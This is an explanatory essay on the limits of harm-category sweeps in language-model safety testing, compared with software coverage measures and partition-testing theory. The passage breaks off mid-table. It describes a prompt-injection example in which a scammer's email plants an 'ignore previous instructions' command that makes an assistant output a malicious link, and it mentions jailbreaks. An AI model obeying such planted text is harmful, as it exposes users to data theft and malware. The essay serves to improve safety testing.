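# Why testing every harm category does not test every way a language model can fail

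## Harm taxonomies and the category sweep

A harm taxonomy is a list of the kinds of harmful outcome that a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, should not produce or assist. Each entry is a harm category, such as encouraging self-harm or helping to make a chemical weapon. Language models try to answer nearly anything a person types, so nobody can list in advance every request that might lead to harm, but a list of the kinds of harmful outcome can fit on a page. Developers and auditors use these taxonomies to plan their safety tests and report on them, often stating that they tested the model in every category.

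A category sweep is a test campaign that runs at least a set number of tests in every category of a taxonomy. Reporting that a sweep is finished sounds like claiming that the testing is complete. Whether it is complete depends on what the tests cover, and software testers have long used "cover" in several senses, where coverage in one sense does not guarantee coverage in another.

Many of these tests are called red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. They can adapt their approach to the system, unlike a benchmark, which has a fixed set of test questions and a fixed way of scoring. Their findings depend on who they are, what instructions they received, how many rounds of attack they ran and whether the model could use tools.

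In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft's red team plays both hostile users and ordinary users who run into trouble by accident. They advise starting from a harm that could occur in the world and working back to how an adversary could cause it, because findings reached in that order are more likely to matter. That is a sensible reason to organise tests by outcome, and a taxonomy of outcomes is the natural tool for doing so. They also warn against confusing red-teaming with safety benchmarking, because a benchmark measures harms that someone has already named, and a model with new abilities may cause harms that nobody has named.

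### Two lists in current use

The best-documented short list comes from AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers that develops standard tests for AI. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark's 12 categories into three groups. Five are physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy. Two, sexual content and specialised advice (on elections, money, health or law), are contextual, meaning they are harmful in some applications and harmless in others.

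Each entry describes acceptable and unacceptable responses. Under suicide and self-harm, an acceptable response may give information about suicide, and may even encourage smoking or extreme sports, where injury is not the aim. An unacceptable response enables, encourages or endorses intentional self-harm, such as suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. Some entries are very broad. "Nonviolent crimes" covers labour trafficking, money laundering, arson, illegal drug-making and hacking.

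Ghosh and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Their taxonomy classifies hazardous content in a model's responses, but they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm.

The 12 categories are still current. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses version 1.4 of the assessment standard, which keeps them. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, also from MLCommons, reports that 109 models have been benchmarked.

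AIR 2024 is a much finer list, with four levels. Its 4 broad headings divide into 16, those into 45, and those into 314 categories at the bottom. Its compilers worked from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a critical review of such benchmarks. For example, AILuminate mentions fraud as one example of a financial crime within "nonviolent crimes", while AIR 2024 gives fraud its own third-level heading, near separate headings for academic dishonesty and misrepresentation, and divides it further. Privacy is a single entry in AILuminate, but AIR 2024 has one third-level heading for unauthorised privacy violations and another for types of sensitive data.

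Two competent groups can produce harm taxonomies of very different sizes. The MLCommons working group chose its 12 hazards by consensus, while the compilers of AIR 2024 took their 314 risk categories from laws and company rules. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that AIR 2024 does not specify which risks might emerge outside those sources.

### From category to test

To get prompts for each hazard in AILuminate, MLCommons hired three suppliers and required them to spread their prompts evenly over the 12 hazards and two imagined users. The "naive" user asks directly for something hazardous. The "knowledgeable" user knows a little about AI safety and offers a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher. Neither represents an expert attacker who revises each attempt based on the last. AILuminate has two sets of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 prompts per hazard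 in each. One set is for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other confidential for grading. Suppliers could produce some prompts as variants of a new seed prompt, and they had to declare whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt.

Instructions for human red-teamers often name the harm category to test. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reproduces instructions from KAIST, a South Korean university, that asked participants to collect harmful responses about *jibangdae*, the country's provincial universities. The instructions told them to think of stereotypes, hold multi-turn conversations with the AI and judge how harmful its replies were.

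For its own simulations, the paper uses a short script to write such briefs from a template. The template begins "Write instructions for red-teamers, tasking them to surface examples of", followed by the name of a risk area and its definition. At the most detailed level, the script also adds a specific example. For each new category, it changes only the name and definition.

Other systems automate the tests. *SIRAJ* (2025) presents a method for testing agents, which are language models that act through tools. The method starts from a category such as "leak private information" and looks for more specific outcomes within it, such as leaking a password, while varying whether the user's instruction or something in the agent's environment triggers the leak. *CART* (2026), another automated method, starts from a set of seed cases and selects and reports tests along dimensions set by the taxonomy.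 The categories therefore guide both how prompts are generated and how results are reported.

### Scoring, and what a category label names

Red-teaming used to yield mostly descriptions of weaknesses. It now often yields a number, the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. For n attempts:

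attack success rate = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] ÷ n

P is the harmful request behind an attempt, and R is the model's response. The tester may send the request unchanged or transform it first, for example by adding a suffix or encoding it. J is the judge, which returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for success and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or a second language model.

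Changing any of these ingredients can change the rate. Some published studies count an attack as successful if the model does not refuse, others if it makes a real attempt at an answer, and others only if the answer achieves the hazardous purpose. Maple and colleagues give this as one reason they could not always reproduce published rates. A rate based on the attacker's best result from several tries also measures something different from a rate over single tries. The judge only approximates the assessment the tester needs. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the tester wants to know how the response would fare under the true criteria, such as an expert's ruling on whether it broke the policy.

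In AILuminate, the judge evaluates the response and uses the prompt only as context. Under version 1.4 of the standard, the judge gives most responses two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable and one for how far it gives practical help. A response can condemn an act and still explain how to commit it. MLCommons grades a system mostly by comparing it with a reference system, and gives its top grade only to systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

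Because the judge looks at the response, a category label can describe either what a prompt asks for or what the model produces. The two often match, as when a prompt asks for a bomb recipe and gets one. But if a user asks how to lower a tax bill and the model explains how to launder money, the prompt belongs under specialised advice and the response under nonviolent crimes. If a user asks for a short biography of a town councillor and the model invents a conviction for theft, the request falls in no harm category, but the response is defamation by AILuminate's definition because it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

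Ghosh and colleagues note that a prompt may have a single assigned category while the response to it is unacceptable under another, or under several. Their human annotators need only decide whether a response is unacceptable under any category, without saying which. A table built from those verdicts alone could sort failures only by the prompts' assigned categories. A tester who reports 100 defamation tests normally means 100 prompts that sought a defamatory answer, though the model could also have defamed someone in response to other prompts.

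### Coverage and failure

Category coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that received at least a set number of tests. If the tester sets the minimum at m tests:

category coverage = (number of categories with at least m tests) ÷ (number of categories in the taxonomy)

Maple and colleagues built a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. It makes them from plain requests called seed prompts, with 24 in each of 11 AILuminate categories. It deliberately leaves out the twelfth category, specialised advice, because that category requires little more than a disclaimer, and a user who resorts to a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. With m at 24, the benchmark's category coverage is 11 ÷ 12, or about 92%. Adding 24 seed prompts on specialised advice would raise it to 100%. The formula does not include test results, so coverage would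 be the same whether a model failed every test or passed them all.

A failure is an occasion when the model produces an outcome it should not. The failure space is the set of all situations in which the model would fail. These situations differ in mechanism, context and route as well as in the kind of harm, so the failure space is harder to write down than a harm taxonomy.

An example from Bullwinkel and colleagues helps distinguish the terms. An assistant summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with a hidden instruction for the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. The user clicks the link, which steals data or installs malware.

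- The route is the way the situation leads to the harmful outcome. In this case it is text that the scammer planted in an email. It could also be a plain request, a disguised request, or an ordinary task that goes wrong with no attacker involved.
- The mechanism is the process in the model or the surrounding system that turns the situation into a failure. Language models often struggle to distinguish the system's instructions from the material they are supposed to work on, and the scammer exploits that weakness.
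- The context is the set of conditions in which the model acts, such as its language, the length of the conversation, its tools and its permissions. This assistant has permission to read mail from strangers.

The assistant's failure space, which nobody has fully listed, contains the scammer's message and every rewording of it that would also succeed. It may also contain the same trick in a calendar invitation, or a harmless request for a summary that leads the assistant to give someone's home address to the wrong person.

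Suppose a developer has a taxonomy of 12 categories and writes 100 prompts for each. Every prompt is in English and direct, meaning it asks for the harmful thing without disguise. Each is also single-turn, so the exchange ends after the model replies once. The developer runs all 1,200 tests and the judge finds no failures. With m at 100, category coverage is 12 ÷ 12, or 100%.

The numbers are invented, but the design is close to practice. The first version of AILuminate also covered 12 categories with single-turn prompts in English. Its official set has ten times as many prompts, and half of them come from the user who offers a misleading excuse.

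The developer can truthfully write in its release documents that it tested the model in every harm category and found no failures, but it is still unclear how much of the range of possible failures those tests covered.

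## Requirements, input, structural and fault coverage in software testing

Software testers express how much a set of tests covers as a ratio, and the meaning of the ratio depends on its denominator. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, classify the measures partly by where the tester finds the list of things to cover. It may come from the program's specification, from its code, or from the range of inputs it accepts. A tester can also start from a set of faults, meaning defects in the software, and ask how many of them the tests would catch. This gives four kinds of coverage:

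requirements coverage = (stated requirements that at least one test exercises) ÷ (all stated requirements)

input coverage = (classes of input that at least one test reaches) ÷ (all classes, under a stated rule for dividing the inputs)

structural coverage = (parts of the program, of a stated type, that the tests exercise) ÷ (all parts of that type)

fault coverage = (faults in a defined set that at least one test detects) ÷ (all faults in that set)

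Requirements, input and structural coverage, like category coverage, do not depend on the test results. Fault coverage is closest to what a tester wants to know, but its denominator has to be a set of faults that somebody chose, because the set of faults in a program is usually unknowable, as Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) note in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*

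### The triangle program

A classic exercise from Glenford Myers's textbook *The Art of Software Testing* shows how far the four can diverge. A program receives the lengths of three sides, a, b and c, and classifies the triangle. Suppose the lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 100 and there are four requirements: the program must answer "not a triangle" if the sides cannot meet, "equilateral" if all three are equal, "isosceles" if exactly two are equal, and "scalene" if all three differ. A programmer writes this:

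```
if a + b <= c or a + c <= b or b + c <= a: return "not a triangle"
if a == b and b == c: return "equilateral"
if a == b or b == c: return "isosceles"
return "scalene"
```

The third line has a fault. The programmer forgot to compare a with c, so the program wrongly calls a triangle with sides 3, 5, 3 scalene.

A tester working from the requirements writes one test for each: 1, 2, 5 (not a triangle); 3, 3, 3 (equilateral); 3, 3, 5 (isosceles); and 3, 4, 5 (scalene). The program answers all four correctly. Requirements coverage is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%, but the tests have not detected the fault.

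To measure input coverage, the tester needs a rule for dividing inputs into classes. Counting every combination of lengths separately gives a million inputs, of which the tests try four. A more useful rule gives eight classes: three for impossible triangles (one for each side that could be too long), one for equilateral triangles, three for isosceles triangles (one for each pair of sides that could match), and one for scalene triangles. The four tests cover four of these eight classes.

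Structural coverage depends on which parts of the code the tester counts. Each of the three "if" lines can come out true or false, and the four tests produce all six outcomes, so decision coverage is also complete. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. It also requires the tests to show that each comparison can change the result of its line while the other comparisons on that line stay fixed. The four tests show this for three of the program's seven comparisons. Three more tests (1, 5, 2; 5, 1, 2; and 5, 3, 3) cover the other four, and the program passes those too. No measure of the existing code requires a test of the comparison between a and c, because that comparison is missing from the code.

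Fault coverage can be measured with six faulty copies of a corrected program. Three each omit a different comparison from the isosceles line, one has "or" instead of "and" in the equilateral line, one lacks the first line, and one has < instead of the first <=. The table shows how many of the six the tests detect. It also adds an eighth test, 3, 5, 3, which is the first to expose the programmer's mistake.

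| Coverage | Denominator | 4 tests | 7 tests | 8 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 4 requirements | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Structural (decision) | 6 outcomes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Structural (MC/DC) | 7 comparisons | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Input | 8 classes | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Fault | 6 chosen faults | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Even the eight tests do not detect one chosen fault, writing < instead of <=. This fault changes the result only when two sides add up exactly to the third, as in 1, 2, 3. The test 1, 2, 5 is in the same input class as 1, 2, 3 but does not detect the fault.

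### Two measurements for aircraft software

Makers of airborne software have long sought approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, by following the DO-178B standard. Under both DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, developers first write tests from the requirements and check that every requirement has one. They then run those tests and measure how much of the code they exercised. The coverage required depends on how dangerous a failure would be. Under DO-178B, software whose failure could prevent safe flight and landing needs full modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the next level down needs full decision coverage, and the level below that needs every statement to run at least once.

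*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives three reasons why the first step is not enough. The requirements may not describe everything the code does. They may be too coarse to call for a test of each behaviour, as happened with "isosceles". And tests written from requirements cannot confirm that the code has no unintended functions.

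Suppose a programmer had left a debugging line at the top of the triangle program that returned "scalene" whenever a was 77. Each of the four requirements would still have a passing test, but decision coverage would drop to 7 of 8 outcomes, and the tester would find the stray line by tracing the untested outcome.

Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, calls structural coverage a check and balance on requirements-based verification. It does not replace requirements-based tests. When engineers measure coverage and find code that no test ran, Hayhurst and colleagues advise them to find out why and to write any further tests from the requirements. Someone who writes tests from the code tends to assume that what the code does is correct, and has no way to notice a requirement that nobody implemented.

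MC/DC is itself a compromise, since testing every combination of conditions in a decision with n inputs takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1. Some avionics code contains expressions with 36 inputs, and testing every combination for one of them would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, studied about 6,000 lines of code that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation. They tested the software against its specification in a simulator, then measured the tests' modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Most of the code the tests had missed handled errors, such as a failed sensor or a clock that had jumped backwards. Some of these features were not in the specification, so testers working from it would not have thought to test them.

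The measurement also exposed a mistake in how the software recorded the solar paddles. An older version stored a single bit for "deployed", and a newer one stored four, one for each paddle, but parts of the code still checked for the old value. The software therefore used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite once the paddles were out. The effect was too small for the simulator tests to reveal. This is only one satellite, and most of the additional tests found nothing wrong, but the rest found errors that the specification-based tests had missed.

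Tests that cover every requirement can still leave much of a program untested. Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006) measured this in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, using the part of an aircraft's flight guidance system that decides which modes are active. They had 293 requirements in formal logic and a working model of the system that met them all. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states, generated one test for each requirement. Those 293 tests achieved 46.42% decision coverage of the model and 0.32% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

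The second number is so low because most of the requirements have the form "if A happens, B must follow." The model checker usually satisfied these in the easiest way, with a test in which A never happened. For example, a requirement about what follows when the pilot engages the autopilot holds trivially in a test that leaves the autopilot off. Whalen and colleagues then required each test to make the "if" part true. With the same number of tests, decision coverage rose to 85.75% and MC/DC to 23.87%. A third set, which required a test for each condition that could affect whether a requirement held, had 715 tests and reached 53.53% MC/DC.

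A human tester would rarely write tests that do as little as those in the first set, so 0.32% is best read as a sign of how little requirements coverage can guarantee, not as a typical result. Whalen and colleagues also measured only how much of the model the tests exercised and did not count the faults they would find.

### Seeded faults, mutants and what coverage predicts

Testers can't count the real faults in a program, but they can estimate the number by fault seeding, in which they plant known faults and see how many the tests find. If the tests find 15 of 20 planted faults and also 30 real ones, the testers can estimate that they have found about three-quarters of the real faults, which would leave about 10. This assumes that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) cites earlier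 work in which faults planted by hand were harder to find than real ones, which would make the estimate of 10 too high.

Mutation testing automates the process. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a deleted call. If a test fails on a mutant, testers say it has killed the mutant. Their estimate of fault coverage is the mutation score:

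mutation score = (mutants killed) ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program. For example, a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one runs the same way whether it stops at exactly 10 or at 10 or more. No test can kill such a mutant, and no general procedure can identify all equivalent mutants.

Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to test whether structural coverage predicts fault detection. They built 31,000 test suites for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, by drawing tests at random from those the developers had written. The suites had fixed sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured each suite's structural coverage and the share of mutants it killed, ranked the suites by each measure, and compared the rankings with a correlation coefficient that is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they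 are unrelated.

When the researchers ignored suite size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of equal size, it was mostly low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for one program, Joda Time, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for another, Apache POI. Stricter kinds of structural coverage predicted effectiveness little better than simple ones. The researchers concluded that coverage helps to find neglected parts of a program but makes a poor target. One weakness is that they counted every mutant the developers' full suite missed as equivalent to the original program, up to 35% of the mutants in one case, though some may have been detectable.

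Gopinath and colleagues, at the same conference, found a strong correlation between coverage and mutants killed across about 250 Java projects, and adding suite size did not improve their predictions. Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes joined Chen and others in trying to settle the matter. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading, because developers do not draw tests at random or aim for a certain number. They write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, and coverage grows along with the number of tests, so the question of which one explains fault detection has no good answer.

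Chen and colleagues also show that the correlation has a ceiling when a study looks at one fault at a time. In one example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect a real fault. A random tenth of the tests would include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. At that detection rate, the correlation could not exceed 0.56 even if the relationship were perfect. This objection is weaker against Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands of mutants, but the objection about random suites does apply to them.

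More thorough test suites do tend to find more faults, so it would be wrong to cite the 2014 study as proof that coverage is useless. But nobody in this dispute holds that a program with full coverage and no failed tests is free of faults. Researchers in the 1970s looked for a rule for choosing tests that would guarantee this. Zhu and colleagues recount that it soon became clear that no computable rule could meet the conditions those researchers had set.

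### From programs to language models

A harm taxonomy corresponds to the requirements list, and category coverage is a form of requirements coverage. Context and route are ways to divide the inputs. The closest equivalent to a software fault is a mechanism that causes failures, such as the model's difficulty distinguishing instructions from the text it is processing.

A harm category is a negative requirement: the model must never produce a certain kind of output. A single correct answer shows that the triangle program can recognise at least one equilateral triangle. But "never produce a bomb recipe" is a claim about every input, so one failed test can refute it, while a passed test supports it only for the input it used. In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said of testing in general that it can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

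Testing can establish a negative requirement for a very small program such as the triangle program, because a tester could run it on all million inputs. A language model has far too many inputs for this. It reads text in pieces called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 20 tokens long. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request once and comply with the same prompt the next time. No set of tests that anyone could run would therefore show that a model meets the negative requirement, even if it passed them all.

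A category sweep is better than the weakest of Whalen and colleagues' test sets. Its prompts ask for the harmful thing, with perhaps a thousand in each category, whereas a request for a pancake recipe would satisfy "never produce a bomb recipe" trivially. The sweep is closer to their second test set, which made the "if" part of each requirement true. Those tests reached most of the decisions in the software model but showed the separate effect of fewer than a quarter of the conditions.

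One limit of the comparison with software is that a language model has no lines of code that correspond to its behaviours. Its code is mostly a general procedure for multiplying large tables of numbers, and those numbers hold what the model has learned. One harmless prompt runs nearly all of that code, so statement coverage is close to complete after the first test and cannot show which behaviours remain untested. Researchers have proposed counting the model's internal units instead, but there is no accepted counterpart to MC/DC. A developer who has tested every harm category therefore has no equivalent of the measurement that can show aircraft engineers, even after they have met every requirement, that their tests never ran the error handling. Structural coverage is not a strong predictor of fault detection, which makes the loss smaller, but even Inozemtseva and Holmes accept its one use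 here, finding neglected parts of a program.

A language model also has no full specification. The aircraft standard treats code with no requirement behind it as a warning sign, but nearly everything a language model can do has no requirement behind it, because the model learned its abilities from text and nobody wrote a requirement for each one. Covering every listed requirement is therefore less informative for a language model than for an aircraft. The comparison with software testing is also less exact, because "fault" has a clear meaning only when the right output has been agreed on. Geometry determines the right output for the triangle program, but people can disagree about whether a language model's answer about medication is helpful or dangerous, so two testers may count different failures.

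An untested input class is a bigger worry when someone gains by finding it, even if it is rare in ordinary use. If users typed in triangles at random, few would have a equal to c, so the programmer's mistake would seldom matter. Satellites meet rare conditions, but nothing searches for the ones their engineers forgot to test. People do search for jailbreaks in language models, and they share the ones that work.

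All three differences make a finished sweep weaker evidence than the same score would be in aviation, but a fourth works in the sweep's favour. Hand-written code can do anything on a single input, as the stray line did when a was 77. A trained model may treat similar requests alike, because it learned from many examples and has no separate line for each. If a model that refuses one request for a bomb recipe also refuses all the others, then one test is enough to cover them all, and the sweep covers many more requests than the prompts it contains.

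## Why a passed test does not vouch for the rest of its harm category

A harm category is homogeneous if its members either all pass or all fail. One test then speaks for every other member, and a sweep with a single test in each of 12 homogeneous categories would settle everything in the taxonomy. The argument against relying on category coverage is that harm categories are not like this:

1. A harm taxonomy sorts situations by the outcome to avoid.
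2. A passed test speaks for the untested members of its category only if the category is homogeneous.
3. Sharing an outcome does not make the members of a category homogeneous.
4. Therefore, a sweep that covers every category and finds no failures does not show that the categories are free of failures.

Developers define harm categories by outcome. An AILuminate entry, for example, describes unacceptable responses, whatever the user typed to get them. "Specialised advice" fits this pattern less well, since it names a subject as much as an outcome. But no entry separates plain requests from planted text, or short conversations from long ones. A category therefore covers every situation in which the model could produce the outcome, and each situation includes both a prompt and a context.

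The conclusion is only that a sweep alone cannot show that a model has no failures. A model that passes may still have none. The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises.

### What one test can stand for

The second premise comes from research on partition testing, in which a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and runs at least one test in each. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked when passing a set of tests would show that a program is correct. They wanted the rule for choosing tests to be reliable and valid, as Zhu and colleagues explain. A rule is reliable if all the test sets it allows give the same verdict, and valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one of those test sets would expose it.

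A rule can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the rule is to write 100 direct English prompts for each harm category, and the model fails only when someone plants an instruction in an email. The model will pass every batch of prompts, so the rule is reliable, but it isn't valid because no batch could expose the failure. A developer who repeats the test with new prompts may take a second pass as confirmation, even though neither test could have found the problem.

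Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, extended this theory by describing a good class of inputs, which they called "revealing." Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call such a class "homogeneous." They write that when partition testing goes wrong in practice, it is because a class lacked this property, so the tester's input succeeded but another input from the same class failed in use.

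The faulty triangle program gets the isosceles triangle 3, 3, 5 right but 3, 5, 3 wrong, so passing one test in that class does not show that it will pass the others. Splitting the class by which two sides match, and testing each group, would have exposed the mistake. Someone can find such a split after any failure, but the tester needs it beforehand.

Hamlet and Taylor prove a small theorem that shows why perfect classes are so hard to get. Each input has two labels, the program's answer and the correct answer, and inputs that share both labels form a class. The program is therefore right on every member of a class or wrong on every member. For example, one class holds the isosceles triangles that the program classifies as isosceles, and another holds those it classifies as scalene. The theorem states that testing one input from every nonempty class succeeds if and only if the program is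 correct.

If the test succeeds, every class in which the two labels differ must be empty, and in the remaining classes every answer is right by definition. But a tester can pick an input from the class of isosceles triangles that the program calls scalene only by already knowing a triangle that the program gets wrong, and can safely skip that class only by knowing that it is empty. Showing that all such classes are empty would prove the program correct, which makes running the tests unnecessary. If the classes are imperfect, the tester has much the same problem as before.

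*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, a 2014 theoretical paper by Böhme and Paul, notes that its definition of homogeneous classes requires a program to always give the same output for the same input, which language models usually do not. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a category in which every prompt causes failure equally often. Even in such a category, one pass is weak evidence, because a model that fails one time in ten will pass a single test 90% of the time. But 100 direct prompts would give a fair estimate of the failure rate for the whole category, including its untested parts.

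A test can support conclusions about a harm category even if the category's members don't all behave identically. If a model refuses 100 differently worded requests for a bomb recipe, it will probably refuse the next one too. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form: a pass is evidence about untested members to the extent that they share whatever made the model pass.

### Why a shared outcome is not enough

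An assistant with access to a user's email could reveal somebody's home address in three ways. In the first, the user asks for an ex-partner's address, and the result depends on whether the model recognises the request as harmful and refuses. In the second, a stranger's message contains a hidden instruction to send the address, and the result depends on whether the model can distinguish its instructions from the text it is reading. In the third, there is no harmful request to refuse, because the user asks the assistant to forward a harmless summary and the assistant includes the address by mistake.

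All three belong under privacy, but passing a test of the first is evidence about refusal and provides little evidence about the other two mechanisms. A test of the second would probably reveal more about how the assistant handles planted instructions in other categories, such as one to output a fraudulent link, than about how it handles plain requests for an address.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998) that "fault" has no precise definition, because programmers can usually correct the same failure in many different ways. They instead use the concept of a failure region, the set of failing inputs that a particular change to the program would fix. If a developer fixed the model's trouble with planted instructions, the change would remove some failures in privacy, nonviolent crimes and defamation, but leave others in all three.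 Sorting failures by outcome therefore splits this failure region across several categories.

The same thing happens in ordinary software. Böhme and Paul point out that a class defined by one branch of a program's code may contain several homogeneous classes, so tests that cover every branch can still miss some of them.

A working jailbreak is enough to establish the third premise for its category. It gets the model to produce something it refuses when a user asks plainly, so the category contains at least one pass and one failure. The jailbreak does not show how much failure rates vary within the category, which experiments would have to measure.

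The best objection to the third premise is that trained models tend to treat similar requests alike. This is most plausible for requests that resemble the ones in the sweep. The reason to expect the same result gets weaker as situations get further from a plain request.

### Partition testing against random testing

A defender of the sweep could drop the assumption of homogeneity and claim only that dividing tests among categories is a good way to find failures. A clean result would then be strong evidence, though not proof. Software researchers have examined this claim by comparing partition testing with random testing, which ignores the classes and draws inputs from the whole range.

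Let θ be the share of all inputs that fail and n the number of tests. In partition testing, let θᵢ be the share of inputs that fail in class i, nᵢ the number of tests in that class, and k the number of classes. The chance of finding at least one failure is:

random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

partition testing: 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

In each case the formula is 1 minus the chance that every test passes. The comparison assumes that classes do not overlap, which is only roughly true of harm categories. It also assumes that the tester draws inputs at random from the whole of each class, which is not true of a sweep using only direct English prompts.

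Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation in 1984 and found, to general surprise, that partition testing was only slightly better. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the simulation with many more settings. One of Duran and Ntafos's cases had 25 classes of inputs, with one test in each. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing had a 75% chance of finding a failure, and random testing had a 66% chance. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every variation of this model that Hamlet and Taylor tried.

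They then made the classes with high failure rates smaller, so that random tests would hit them less often. Random testing was then as little as 77% as effective as partition testing. Making the classes less homogeneous hurt partition testing less than they expected, and the largest loss they found was 22%. They concluded that a few classes with very high failure rates are more useful than many nearly homogeneous classes with ordinary rates.

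This does not count against the second premise, because the simulations measured the chance of finding a failure. A failure is easy to find in a class where 80% of inputs fail, even though the class is mixed. But if a test in a mixed class passes, the tester still has no grounds for assuming that the other inputs would pass too.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out mathematically when partition testing does better than random testing and when it does worse. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) summarise the result in *Proportional Sampling Strategy*, a review of this research. Partition testing does well when failing inputs are concentrated enough that at least one class has a high failure rate. It can do many times worse than random testing when failures are thinly spread through classes that get too few tests. If all classes are the same size and get the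 same number of tests, partition testing is never worse than random testing, and the two are equally good when the failures are divided equally among the classes.

In an invented example, a program accepts 1,000 inputs and fails on ten of them. The tester has time for two tests. Partition testing divides the inputs into two classes and runs one test in each.

| How the tester chooses | Chance of finding a failure |
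|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.99% |
| A class of 10 containing every failure, and a class of 990 | 100% |
| A class of 10 containing no failures, and a class of 990 | 1.01% |
| Two classes of 500, with every failure in one | 2.00% |
| Two classes of 500, with five failures in each | 1.99% |

The tester in the third row wasted half the tests on a small class with no failures. The tester in the second row was lucky, or already suspected where the failures were.

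The time each test takes also matters. Böhme and Paul imagine an ideal tester who never takes two inputs from the same homogeneous class. When the goal is to establish that a program works on 90% of its inputs, even this tester does worse than random testing if each carefully chosen test takes more than about 4.1 times as long as a random one.

In 1998, Frankl and colleagues summed up the theoretical studies as showing that random testing was a surprisingly good competitor to partition testing but seldom better. One can also construct cases in which partition testing is much better, though nobody knew how often they occur in practice. Dividing inputs into classes therefore does not guarantee a powerful test. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about 1 time in 25.

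### Twelve combinations out of 240

The developer in the earlier example ran 1,200 direct, single-turn English prompts, 100 in each of 12 harm categories. Suppose people use the model in four contexts: a single exchange in English, a long conversation in English, a single exchange in another language, and work with tools. Suppose also that harm can arise through five routes: a plain request, a request with a misleading excuse, an encoded request, planted text, and an ordinary task gone wrong. Each category then contains 4 × 5 = 20 combinations of context and route, for a total of 12 × 20 = 240.

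The sweep tests one combination in each category, the plain request in a single English exchange. It therefore covers all the categories with only 12 of the 240 combinations, or 5%.

Suppose the model fails 30% of the time in six of the 228 combinations the sweep did not reach, and never fails anywhere else. In the formula for partition testing, each of those six has nᵢ = 0. Any number raised to the power of zero is 1, so the six failure rates do not affect the result. The chance of finding a failure is 1 − 1 = 0, and it would still be zero with a million prompts in each category.

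If the developer had spread the same 1,200 tests evenly, each of the 240 combinations would have received five, and the six bad ones would have received 30 in total. The chance that all 30 pass is 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000. The table compares this plan with others, treating all combinations as equally large.

| Plan | Tests | Category coverage, with m at 1 | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
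| Plain requests in single English exchanges | 1,200 | 100% | 0% |
| One test in each combination | 240 | 100% | 88% |
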